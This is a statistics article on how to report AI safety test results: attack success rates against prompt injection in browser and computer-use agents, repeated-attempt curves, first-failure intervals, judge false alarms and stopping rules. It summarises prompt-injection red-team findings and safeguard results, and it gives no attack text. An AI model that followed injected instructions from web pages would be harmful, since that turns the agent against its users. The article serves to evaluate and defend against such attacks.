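| Sonnet 5, browser | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 12 |

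In the computer-use test, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13, which had 200 attempts each, so the average does not match the measured rate of any single scenario.

The two ways of counting can also lead to different conclusions about which model is safer. In the browser test, attacks succeeded four times as often per attempt against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5. But they succeeded in 11 scenarios for Opus 5 and 9 for Sonnet 5, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone whose agent will meet the same dangerous page repeatedly would therefore prefer Sonnet 5, while the models would look about equal to someone worried about how many kinds of web page are dangerous.

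Unequal scenarios may not explain the whole gap, because attempts at the same scenario also aren't independent. An attacker that learns from its failures should do better on later attempts, which would raise the later figures above the prediction, while one that keeps trying small variations on a bad idea would bring them below it. The cards don't separate these effects, but it seems unlikely that learning or repetition alone could put all 15 successes in one of the 14 scenarios.

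Human attackers' successes are also uneven. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the public competition that the newer benchmark builds on. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers tried to collect up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, but some pairings had fewer than nine and some had none.

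They also found that each model's total number of successful attacks rose almost linearly with the number of attempts. This total can keep rising while the curves above flatten because it includes repeated successes against the same scenario, whereas the curves show the share of scenarios broken at least once.

The attack success rate here depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants could try an attack, look at the response, and submit it for judging only if it seemed to have worked. Successful attacks made up 3.2% of all attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions.

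### How unequal scenarios flatten the curve

Give each scenario i its own chance pᵢ of breaking on one attempt, and assume that attempts at the same scenario are independent. The expected share of scenarios broken within k attempts is then the average, over all scenarios, of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

For one attempt, the share of scenarios broken equals the average success rate. For more attempts, it is always lower than the formula gives for that average rate, unless every scenario has the same success rate. A scenario counts as broken after one success, so further successes against a weak scenario raise the average rate per attempt but not the share broken.

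A simple mixture comes close to the Opus 4.5 figures. In this mixture, 63% of scenarios break on 7.5% of attempts, and the other 37% never break. The average rate per attempt is 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. Ten attempts break 54% of the vulnerable scenarios, which is 34% of all scenarios. A hundred attempts break nearly all the vulnerable scenarios, which is about 63% of all scenarios.

A different mixture fits just as well, with 60% of scenarios breaking on 7.75% of attempts and the other 40% on 0.08%, or one attempt in 1,250.

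| | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | | |
| All scenarios equal | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 37% never break | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
| 40% break at 0.08% | 4.7% | 33.5% | 63.1% | 82% | 100% |

The two mixtures are almost impossible to tell apart at 100 attempts, but at 10,000, more than a third of the scenarios in one remain unbroken, while none do in the other. The published figures can't show which mixture is closer to the truth, because 100 attempts will usually all fail to break a scenario that breaks once in 1,250. Forecasting beyond the tested number of attempts therefore requires more information about the individual queries.

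Real scenarios are unlikely to fall into two groups. If their rates spread smoothly down towards zero, the curve can follow a *power law*, in which multiplying the number of attempts by a fixed factor always divides the unbroken share by another fixed factor. After k attempts, most scenarios with a rate well above 1/k have broken and most with a rate well below it have not, so the unbroken share is roughly the share of scenarios with a rate below 1/k. If the share below any small rate x is proportional to xᵇ, the unbroken share is proportional to 1/kᵇ. When b is one half, cutting the unbroken share tenfold takes a hundred times as many attempts.

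A single scenario behaves differently. At a fixed rate of 5%, its chance of surviving is 60% after 10 attempts and 0.6% after 100, so ten times as many attempts cut it a hundredfold. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) examines this contrast. Earlier researchers had found power laws when models repeatedly attempted sets of problems and when attackers repeatedly tried to break models' safety rules, but on each problem the chance of continued failure falls exponentially. The paper attributes the power law to a small fraction of problems with extremely low success rates, which dominate the average once the easier problems are solved.

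### What a single score leaves open

The trade outlet VentureBeat compared four developers' documents in spring 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attack success rates grew with the number of attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave one robustness score, 0.963, for known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. Google's card for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. On a public benchmark of 97 tasks, the guardrails that Meta supplies for its open models cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%.

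If OpenAI's score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, 3.7% of attacks succeeded. The chance that at least one of ten attempts at the same query succeeds would then be between 3.7% and 31%, assuming independent attempts on each query. The lower figure holds if attacks always succeed on a few queries and never on the rest, and the higher one if attacks are equally likely to succeed on every query. Opus 5 had the same 3.7% rate per attempt in its browser test without safeguards, and attacks succeeded within ten attempts in 8.5% of scenarios (11 of 129). The two tests are too different to compare the models, but the Opus 5 result shows that the rate within ten attempts can fall well inside the range.

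Anthropic doesn't always report results both per attempt and per environment. In a post on prompt injection defences, it reported a 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, in a browser test that gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment. That figure is the share of attempts the model encountered that succeeded, so it doesn't show how many environments the attacker eventually broke.

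Some evaluations outside prompt injection also omit how failures were distributed across requests. The Opus 5 card reports that the model refused 89% of malicious coding requests in a test of 61 requests, each run 10 times. About 67 of the 610 runs therefore ended without a refusal. Those 67 could have come from as few as 7 requests or from all 61. A developer would fix the problem differently in each case, and could publish the breakdown from the existing runs.

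### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluations of ordinary tasks, where success is desirable, have two standard measures for repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep one that works. *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed, which suits a customer who needs the agent to get every booking right. An attack success rate within k attempts is pass@k with a successful attack counted as a success.

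To estimate either measure for one task, a tester makes n runs and counts the successes, c. The obvious method is to put the observed rate c/n into the formula for independent trials, but on average this gives too low a value for pass@k and too high a value for pass^k. Unbiased estimators instead look at every possible group of k runs among the n:

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

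Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The first estimator is one minus the share of k-run groups in which every run failed, and the second is the share in which every run succeeded. If the runs are independent, both estimators are unbiased, because any group of k runs is as good a sample as k fresh runs.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 14 of 20 runs of one task, and the tester wants the figures for three attempts. There are 1,140 ways to choose 3 runs from 20. Of these, 20 contain only failures and 364 contain only successes.

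- pass@3 is 1 − 20/1,140, or 98.2%
- pass^3 is 364/1,140, or 31.9%

Using 70% directly in the formulas would have given 97.3% and 34.3%. The same agent could accurately be reported as 98% successful or 32% reliable, depending on the measure.

Neither estimator works for k larger than n, so 20 runs give no direct estimate for 100 attempts. Even when k equals n, the estimate can be very uncertain. If all 20 runs succeed, the estimate of pass^20 is 100%, but the exact upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9%, and at that rate the true pass^20 would be 5%.

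Testers calculate each measure for every task, then average the results across tasks. The two averages are closer together when success rates differ between tasks. If every task has a 70% success rate, pass@3 is 97% and pass^3 is 34%. If 70% of tasks always succeed and the rest never do, both are 70%. A wide gap between the measures is therefore a sign that the agent is inconsistent on individual tasks, while a narrow gap means it fails on much the same tasks each time.

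### The Princeton reliability study

Researchers at Princeton University have built a score for this kind of inconsistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models on two benchmarks and rated them on twelve measures in four groups:

- consistency, whether repeated runs give the same outcome, by similar steps and at similar cost
- robustness, whether performance holds up when tools fail or someone rephrases the instructions
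- predictability, whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds
- safety, how often the agent breaks set rules and how much harm results

One measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p̂ − 1)² across tasks, where p̂ is the success rate over several runs of a task. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent with 14 successes in 20 runs of a task would score 0.16 on it. Because consistent failure also scores 1, the measure means little without the success rate.

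This consistency score also depends on the number of runs. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task, its success rate over five runs can't be exactly 50%, and the task's score averages 0.2 instead of 0. With one run, every task scores 1. Using few runs therefore makes an agent look more consistent than it is, and two agents' scores are comparable only if the testers ran each task the same number of times.

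Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose considerably more. Results were similar across the main developers' models, which suggests that the problem is industry-wide. The study covers natural variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, so it complements the prompt injection figures but can't confirm them.

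They also leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat it as a separate requirement, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score well on an average. That seems right, although an agent that rarely commits violations can still get a perfect compliance score on a small benchmark.

### No failures in 129 browser scenarios

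In one test in the Opus 5 card, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, each with ten attempts, when *auto mode* was on. Auto mode adds one safeguard that checks what the agent reads and another that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder reported the result in *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

If the 129 scenarios are independent trials, zero failures gives an exact 95% upper limit of 2.3%, or about one in 43, on the share of scenarios that would break within ten attempts. This limit applies only to Opus 5 with auto mode, since 11 of the same scenarios broke without safeguards. It also covers only ten attempts, and an attacker who can make a hundred may break more scenarios.

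Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate trials would lower the limit to 0.23%, but repeating a scenario adds much less evidence than testing a new one. Without safeguards, all the successful attempts came from 11 of the 129 scenarios, and about 43% of attempts in those 11 succeeded.

The scenarios may not be independent either. Anthropic hand-picked them so that the agent would always see the attack. Suppose they were variations on 20 basic designs, and the agent resisted either all the variations on a design or none of them. The test would then amount to 20 trials, and the upper limit would be 13.9%.

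Zero is also hard to distinguish from a small number in a test of this size. With auto mode on, Opus 4.8 failed in one of the 129 scenarios, on a single attempt. Its upper limit is 3.6%, against 2.3% for Opus 5, so the test is only weak evidence that the newer model is safer in this configuration. Two months earlier, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic had reported zero failures for Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments, with safeguards on and thinking off. The July card lists one failure for Opus 4.8 with thinking off. The safeguards may have changed between the two tests, but one failure is also well within the range consistent with the earlier result of zero.

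## How should the point of first failure be stated?

Suppose a tester gives a model different, randomly drawn queries and reports that it first failed at trial 412. A second tester with fresh queries from the same source could easily get 50 or 1,000. An AI model's point of first failure depends partly on chance, unlike that of a random number generator with a fixed seed.

### How widely first failures scatter

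For the first failure to come at trial k, the first k − 1 trials must be clean and trial k must fail. If trials are independent and share the same failure rate p, the probability of this is

(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ × p

Statisticians call this the *geometric distribution*. The chance that the first failure has come by trial n is the detection probability, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting it equal to a chosen probability q and solving for n gives

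n = ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 trials, the first one has a 5% chance of coming by about trial 52, a 50% chance by trial 693 and a 95% chance by trial 2,995. The middle 90% of first failures therefore covers a range of nearly 58 to one. The single most likely trial is the very first, because every later one requires a longer clean stretch before it.

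The same formulas give an interval for p when the tester knows only that the first failure came at trial 412. The lower limit is the value of p at which a failure by trial 412 would have had a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the value at which 411 trials in a row without a failure would have had a 2.5% chance.

- lower limit: 1 − 0.975^(1/412) = 0.0061%, or 1 in 16,300
- upper limit: 1 − 0.025^(1/411) = 0.89%, or 1 in 112

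The upper end of this 95% interval is about 145 times the lower end. The obvious single estimate, 1/412, comes from a method that overestimates the failure rate on average. When the true rate is 1 in 1,000, dividing one by the trial number of the first failure gives an average estimate of about 7 in 1,000, because the first failure occasionally comes very early and produces a very large estimate.

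Comparing two models by their first failures is just as unreliable. If both have the same small failure rate, the chance that one model's first failure comes at a trial number at least r times the other's is 2/(1 + r). If one model first fails at trial 412 and another at trial 1,300, models with the same failure rate would show a ratio at least that large 48% of the time. The ratio would have to reach 39 for that chance to fall to 5%.

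A tester can get a much better estimate by continuing after the first failure. If the tester plans from the start to stop at the fifth failure, the upper end of the interval is about 6 times the lower end. Planning to stop at the tenth reduces that ratio to about 3.6.

### Detection sizes, intervals and lower bounds

The sample size at which a test reaches a chosen detection probability is more useful to report than the trial on which the first failure occurred. By the formula above, this size is about 0.69/p for a 50% chance of detection and 3/p for 95%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from a company laboratory, gives the 95% size as 299 trials for a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000.

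The accuracy of these sizes depends on the estimate of p. If a developer has seen 8 failures in 4,000 trials, p is about 0.2%, and another tester needs about 350 trials for an even chance of seeing the failure and about 1,500 for a 95% chance. But the 95% interval for p runs from 0.086% to 0.39%, so the number of trials needed for a 95% chance could be from about 760 to 3,500. A report should give that range too.

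When a tester doubles the sample size and checks the results only at each doubling, as PractRand does, the first failure lies between the last size that passed and the first that failed. The right statement is "no failure in the first 256 trials, at least one by 512". Medical statisticians call this *interval censoring*, and *Censoring in Clinical Trials* explains that it arises when doctors check patients only periodically. *Practical guidance for collecting reproducible time-to-event endpoints in retrospective observational oncology studies* recommends recording both the last clear scan and the first positive one, because treating the detection date as the event date can bias results when scans are far apart. When sample sizes double, the first failure may have occurred at barely more than half the reported size.

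The probability of a first failure between trials 257 and 512 is

(1 − p)²⁵⁶ − (1 − p)⁵¹²

which is largest when p is 0.27%. Applying the same 2.5% limits as before gives an interval for p from 0.005% to 1.4%. The number of failures would narrow this, so it belongs in the report as well. It can also reveal a changing rate. If the second 256 trials contained nine failures after none in the first 256, a constant rate would be an unlikely explanation, because nine failures would all land in the second half only one time in 512.

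If a test of 2,000 trials finds no failures, the first-failure point is "greater than 2,000", which statisticians call a *right-censored* result. If p were at its 95% upper limit, 2,000 trials would show a failure 95% of the time, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the 95% detection size is at least 2,000. The 50% detection size is about 0.23 times the 95% size, so it is at least about 460. A second tester could have an even chance of seeing a failure within about 460 trials without contradicting the first result.

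Kaur recommends publishing such a limit instead of only stating that no harmful outputs appeared. If none of the 520 prompts in the AdvBench benchmark produced a harmful output, the limit would be "at most one in 174". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, also recommends checking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients.

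### A Kaplan–Meier curve by hand

A tester who repeats the whole test several times will usually have some series that end in a failure and others that end clean. Averaging the first-failure points of the failing series ignores the clean ones and makes the system look worse than it is. The *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which medical researchers use for patient survival, includes both. At each point tⱼ where a failure occurs, let nⱼ be the number of series still running just before it and dⱼ the number that fail there. The estimated share of series still clean after t trials is the product of

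1 − dⱼ/nⱼ

over all failure points up to t.

Suppose a tester runs eight series of up to 2,000 trials each. Five fail, at trials 90, 260, 412, 700 and 1,150. An outage ends a sixth at trial 500, with no failure up to that point. The other two reach 2,000 trials without a failure.

| Failure at trial | Series still running | Factor | Estimated share still clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 8 | 7/8 | 87.5% |
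| 260 | 7 | 6/7 | 75.0% |
| 412 | 6 | 5/6 | 62.5% |
| 700 | 4 | 3/4 | 46.9% |
| 1,150 | 3 | 2/3 | 31.3% |

The interrupted series counts among those running at trials 90, 260 and 412, then drops out, leaving four series at trial 700 instead of five. The estimated median first-failure point is 700, the first trial at which the estimated share still clean falls below half. The plain average of the five observed first-failure points is 522. With only eight series, the standard error at trial 700 is about 19 percentage points, so the true share still clean there could be anywhere from about 10% to 83%.

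If every trial is a fresh random query, the curve adds little, because the order of the queries doesn't matter. The tester can pool the trials, which gives 5 failures in 7,112, or about 1 in 1,400. The curve is worth drawing when the failure rate may depend on how far a series has gone, as it can in a long agent run.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs by a model with 32 billion parameters, of which 5 failed within the first 25 steps and 6 completed all 400 without failing. If the hazard rate were constant and high enough to end a quarter of runs within 25 steps, only about 1% would complete 400 steps without failing, but 30% did. A single median would hide this split. The paper treats the pattern as something for others to replicate.

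Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, drew Kaplan–Meier curves from 84,540 runs of an AI version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward and end the run, or wait for a larger one. About one run in six ended early, but 72% would have if the initial rate of giving in, 6.2% per step, had continued throughout.

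### Correcting for many tests

The more tests a battery contains, the more likely a faultless model is to fail at least one by chance. If the battery has 200 independent tests, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the average number of false alarms is two.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable false-alarm rate for the whole battery by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 1% across 200 tests, a test should raise an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.01/200, or 0.00005. This works even if the tests aren't independent, because the chance of at least one false alarm is never more than the sum of the tests' separate chances. The stricter threshold lowers each test's power, so a test of a small shift needs about twice as many trials to keep 80% power as it would at a 1% threshold.

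Testers can also confirm suspicious results on fresh data, as generator testers do. After running all 200 tests at the 1% level, they repeat only the ones that failed, with new queries and the same threshold. A given test has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing twice by luck, so the chance of any false alarm across the battery is about 2%. This usually takes fewer queries than enlarging all 200 tests. But if each round has an 80% chance of detecting a real shift, both rounds will detect it only 64% of the time, so the second sample should be larger than the first.

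Holm's method is a less strict version of Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with the Bonferroni threshold, the next smallest with the threshold for one test fewer, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) applies it to ten primary tests and treats everything else as secondary. Naming the main tests matters because the size of the correction depends on the number of tests counted. In *Context Injection*, the difference in early and late failures between the 32-billion-parameter model and a smaller one had a p-value of 0.0029, which was significant under one of the paper's two corrections but not the other.

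A result that is not statistically significant may still be real. *PresenceBench* (2026), which examines how models adapt to a user's state, found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases under one set of instructions and 1 of 72 without them. The p-value was 0.116, or 0.579 after Holm's correction, and the paper reasonably claims no reduction in safety. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 percentage points, so a large reduction is also possible. If the observed rates were the true ones, about 150 cases per group would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

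These corrections apply to tests that use a p-value to evaluate a model. If a person confirms that an agent deleted a customer's files, the failure is real no matter how many other tests the battery contains. But the size of the battery still affects when the first failure comes. If a tester checks the same queries for 200 kinds of failure, each with a rate of 1 in 100,000, the median first failure of any kind comes at about trial 350. Checking for 100 kinds instead would double the median to about 690 with no change in the model. A report therefore needs to name both the test that failed and the battery.

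### Paraphrases and repeated samples

Like repeated attempts at one scenario, a thousand paraphrases of 20 scenarios provide less information than a thousand different scenarios. The *design effect* measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between trials from the same scenario, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective sample size is the total number of trials divided by the design effect.

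*Who Gets Named* (2026) measured this correlation in a study of which people language models name in their answers. Across 2,400 answers, 20 to each of 120 prompts, the correlation was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.9, so the answers were worth about 407 independent ones. With the same correlation, 20 scenarios with 50 paraphrases each would have a design effect of 1 + 49 × 0.258, or 13.6, and the 1,000 trials would be worth about 73 independent ones.

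The loss can be much smaller or larger on other tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones adjusted for related questions on evaluations of Anthropic's models. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the adjusted error was 3.05 times as large, so each question was worth about a ninth of an independent one. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups of related questions alongside the number of questions.

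When a test produces no failures, applying the rule of three to the effective sample size gives only a rough upper limit on the failure rate. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate drawn from a common distribution. With no failures in the 1,000 paraphrases and a correlation of 0.258, that model gives a 95% upper limit of about 1.7%, compared with 0.3% if all trials were independent.

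When a test finds no failures, the tester has to assume a correlation, because the results contain no information about how failures cluster. A correlation estimated from a more common behaviour may not apply. In one dataset in *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile.

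Paraphrases are still useful because wording can change the result. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) found that scores varied across rewordings with the same meaning, and that the number of rewordings needed for a stable average depended on the model and the dataset. When the budget is fixed and the aim is to find rare failures across many situations, adding scenarios is usually more useful than adding paraphrases.

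A report also has to count failures and trials in the same unit. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, which lists four failures among 328 prompts. The developer had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, so anywhere from 4 to 20 responses could have failed. The rate per prompt is 1.2%, but the rate per response could be as low as 0.24%. For attackers who adapt, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred probes, each based on the last reply. A second trial requires starting again with nothing carried over.

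### False alarms from the grader

Someone or something has to decide whether each trial was a failure, and on large tests this is usually another AI model acting as a judge. Let f be the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags and r the share of real failures that it catches. The rate of flagged answers is then

r × p + f × (1 − p)

If the model never fails, p is zero and the flagged rate is f. A faultless model whose judge wrongly flags 1 answer in 1,000 therefore produces the same pattern of first "failures" as a model that has a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and a perfect judge. In either case, 100 trials will probably produce no flags. The chance of at least one flag reaches 50% by trial 693 and 95% by trial 2,995. If the model is faultless, the larger sample has exposed a fault in the judge, which the tester may report as a fault in the model.

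*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates how many views go to content that breaks its rules. When the true violation rate and the judge's false-alarm rate are both 0.1%, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. For rare violations, the team therefore prioritizes reducing false alarms, while still requiring the judge to catch enough real violations.

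Ordinary validation samples are too small to show that a judge is good enough for rare failures. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports comparisons with human labels that found 3 false positives in one set of 200 and 1 in another. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 200, about half of runs would have a false first failure by trial 139. Even a judge with no false positives on 200 good answers could have a false-positive rate of up to 1.5%, which is 15 times the rate of a one-in-a-thousand failure.

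If f and r are known, the *Rogan–Gladen* correction recovers the true rate:

p = (flagged rate − f) / (r − f)

Suppose a judge flags 18 answers in 10,000, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90%. The corrected failure rate is (0.0018 − 0.001)/(0.9 − 0.001), or 0.089%. If the false-alarm rate were 0.15% instead, the corrected rate would fall to 0.033%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides code for the correction and its confidence interval, but when failures are this rare, having people read all 18 flagged answers is easier and safer. Running the same judge on them again is weak confirmation, since it may repeat its mistakes.

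Reading the flagged answers does not reveal failures the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect found in real customer conversations, and notes that no correction can recover the true rate when such a judge flags nothing. In that case, the tester needs human labels, either on a sample of unflagged answers or on planted failures, to measure how much the judge misses.

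### An example report

In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents gave the information needed to adjust for clustering. The report below, on an invented model, includes the exact numbers and the clustering information.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Larch-2, version of 14 August 2026, temperature 1.0, standard customer service instructions, refund tool on |
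| Behaviour | Issues a refund above the limit in its instructions |
| Test | Refund requests from real customers in June 2026, none written as attacks |
| Grader | An AI judge reads every reply, and two people check each flag. The judge caught 47 of 50 planted failures |
| Unit of sampling | One reply to one message, with each message from a different customer |
| Sizes tried | 500, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 messages, each including the earlier ones |
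| Stopping rule | Fixed in advance: continue to 8,000 whatever the results |
| First failure | None in the first 1,000 messages, at least one by 2,000 |
| Failure rate | 6 in 8,000, or 0.075% (95% interval 0.028% to 0.16%) |
| 50% detection size | About 920 messages (420 to 2,500) |
| 95% detection size | About 4,000 messages (1,800 to 10,900) |
| Other tests | One of 12 behaviours checked on the same replies; no confirmed failures on the other 11 |

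The counts at each size were:

| Messages so far | Flagged by the judge | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 7 | 3 |
| 8,000 | 15 | 6 |

Without the human check, the tester would have reported a first failure within 500 messages and a failure rate of 0.19%, two and a half times the confirmed rate. Nine of the 15 flags were false alarms, about one for every 900 good replies. The confirmed rate is probably a little low, because the judge missed 3 of the 50 planted failures. Dividing by its 94% catch rate raises the estimate from 0.075% to 0.080%. This change is much smaller than the width of the interval.

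## What goes wrong when testing stops at the first pass?

A *stopping rule* is a rule for when to end testing, based on the results so far. The tester in the invented Larch-2 report planned to run all 8,000 messages regardless of the results. A tester who stopped at the first clean test would have finished after 500 messages, reported no failures, and missed the six that appeared later.

Suppose a model fails on one query in 500. Its developer plans tests of 100, 1,000 and 3,000 different queries, and will release the model as soon as it completes one of these tests without a failure.

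| Queries in the test | Chance that this model passes | 95% upper limit after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82% | 2.95% |
| 1,000 | 13.5% | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.25% | 0.10% |

Of the three tests, only a clean run of 3,000 queries would rule out a failure rate of one in 500, and this model almost never passes that test. But 82% of the time, the model passes the 100-query test and the developer stops there. The developer runs the larger tests only in the other 18% of cases, when the small test has already exposed the fault.

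The pass at 100 queries is accurate, but a test that small can't rule out a failure rate of one in 500. If that rate matters, it is a mistake to release the model based on that pass, because a million uses would produce about 2,000 failures.

### Running the test again

A developer whose model fails the 1,000-query test may try again with new queries. There is often a respectable reason, such as a suspect grader or a small change to the model's instructions. If the model still fails once in 500 queries, each attempt has a 13.5% chance of coming out clean, so the chance of at least one pass in five attempts is

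1 − (1 − 0.135)⁵ = 52%

Together the five attempts contain 5,000 queries and, on average, ten failures. The chance that all 5,000 pass is about one in 22,000. If the developer needs only one clean attempt to report, the chance of getting one is about one in two.

Reruns also weaken the upper limit. A model with a failure rate of 0.3%, the upper limit for 1,000 clean queries, has a 5% chance of passing one attempt but a 22% chance of passing at least one of five. To keep the overall error below 5%, the Bonferroni correction allows each of the five attempts a 1% chance of error, which raises the number of clean queries needed per attempt from about 1,000 to about 1,530. The correction works only if the developer sets the maximum number of attempts in advance, because any model that sometimes passes will eventually pass if attempts are unlimited.

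If nothing changed between attempts, the simplest remedy is to pool the results of all of them. If the developer changed the model each time, the earlier failures came from older versions, and pooling would count them against a repair that worked. But five ineffective repairs give the same 52% chance of a pass as five plain reruns, so a report should list the failed attempts and what the developer changed after each.

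### Extending a failed test

Adding trials after a failure is a less obvious version of the same error. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester can plan to run 299 trials with no failures allowed, 473 with at most one, 628 with at most two, or 773 with at most three. Each plan is sound if the tester picks it before starting.

Suppose the tester begins with 299 trials, sees a failure, extends to 473, sees another, and continues through the list. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% passes at the first stage 5.0% of the time, and at the later stages another 2.6%, 1.8% and 1.4% of the time. In total, it has a 10.7% chance of passing, more than twice the error that the tester would report. The extra error comes from having four chances to stop at a pass, even though the data at each stage include all the earlier failures.

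### Stopping at a failure

Stopping at a failure carries a different risk, a false alarm, when the failure is a statistical result. A tester who checks after every trial whether a rate has shifted, and stops once the difference looks significant, has many opportunities to find a significant difference by chance. This risk doesn't apply to an unmistakable failure, such as a deleted file, which is real whenever testing stops.

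Armitage, McPherson and Rowe measured this effect in a 1969 paper on repeated significance tests. They calculated how likely a significant result was within the first 50 tests when there was nothing to find, and showed that the probability rises noticeably and quickly. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated their table for a fair coin, with 10,000 runs for each entry, and nearly all the results agreed with the exact calculations to the first significant figure.

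| Coin flips, with a test after each | False alarms at the 5% level | False alarms at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| 50 | 17% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 23% | 5.6% |
| 150 | 26% | 6.6% |

An unbiased model choosing between two equally good job applicants is like a fair coin. A tester who checks after each of 150 choices and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 has about a one-in-four chance of wrongly concluding that the model is biased. A stricter threshold lowers this false-alarm rate, but the rate still grows with more checks.

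A few widely spaced checks can raise the error rate just as much. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a scenario in which ten unadjusted checks raised a 5% error rate to nearly 20%. Testing at the 1.07% level each time brought it back to 5%. Ten checks on ten coin flips raise the error rate less because they share most of their data, and because small counts keep each check's actual error rate below 5%. After ten flips, only 0, 1, 9 or 10 heads counts as significant at the 5% level, and a fair coin gives one of those results just 2.1% of the time.

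Generator testers avoid the problem by waiting for extreme p-values before declaring a failure. With a threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ at either end, the chance of any false alarm across all 2,756 results of the Mersenne Twister run would be below one in a million. AI testers rarely have enough trials to use such a strict threshold.

### Wald's sequential test

The first general remedy came from wartime factories. In *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting*, Armitage (2013) recalls working on inspecting munitions such as fuses. Inspectors would test perhaps 30 from a large batch, then pass or fail the batch if the result was clear and take more samples if it wasn't. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a theory of this practice in a confidential report that became a book in 1947.

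Wald's test compares two possible rates. After every trial, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be under one rate than under the other (the *likelihood ratio*). The tester stops when the ratio is high or low enough to choose between the rates.

Suppose a failure rate of 0.1% is acceptable and 1% is not. A clean trial multiplies the likelihood ratio in favour of 0.1% by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. To hold both kinds of error to about 5%, the tester passes the model when the ratio reaches 0.95/0.05, or 19, and fails it when the ratio falls to 1/19. The model then passes after 326 clean trials, or after 581 trials with one failure. It fails if a second failure comes within the first 185 trials or a third within the first 440.

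A test with a fixed number of trials needs 628 to keep both error rates below 5%. Wald's test takes about 410 on average if the true rate is 0.1%, and about 250 if it is 1%. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of the two rates.

Wald's test has no maximum length, which makes it hard to budget for. The designs that Armitage helped introduce to medicine therefore set an upper limit on the number of comparisons. Large trials run across several hospitals moved towards *group sequential* designs, which allow a small number of planned checks at stricter thresholds. A test that doubles its sample at each check fits this design well. But Armitage found that the committees he served on could rarely predict when they would look at the data, and he came to treat the formal rules as guidance.

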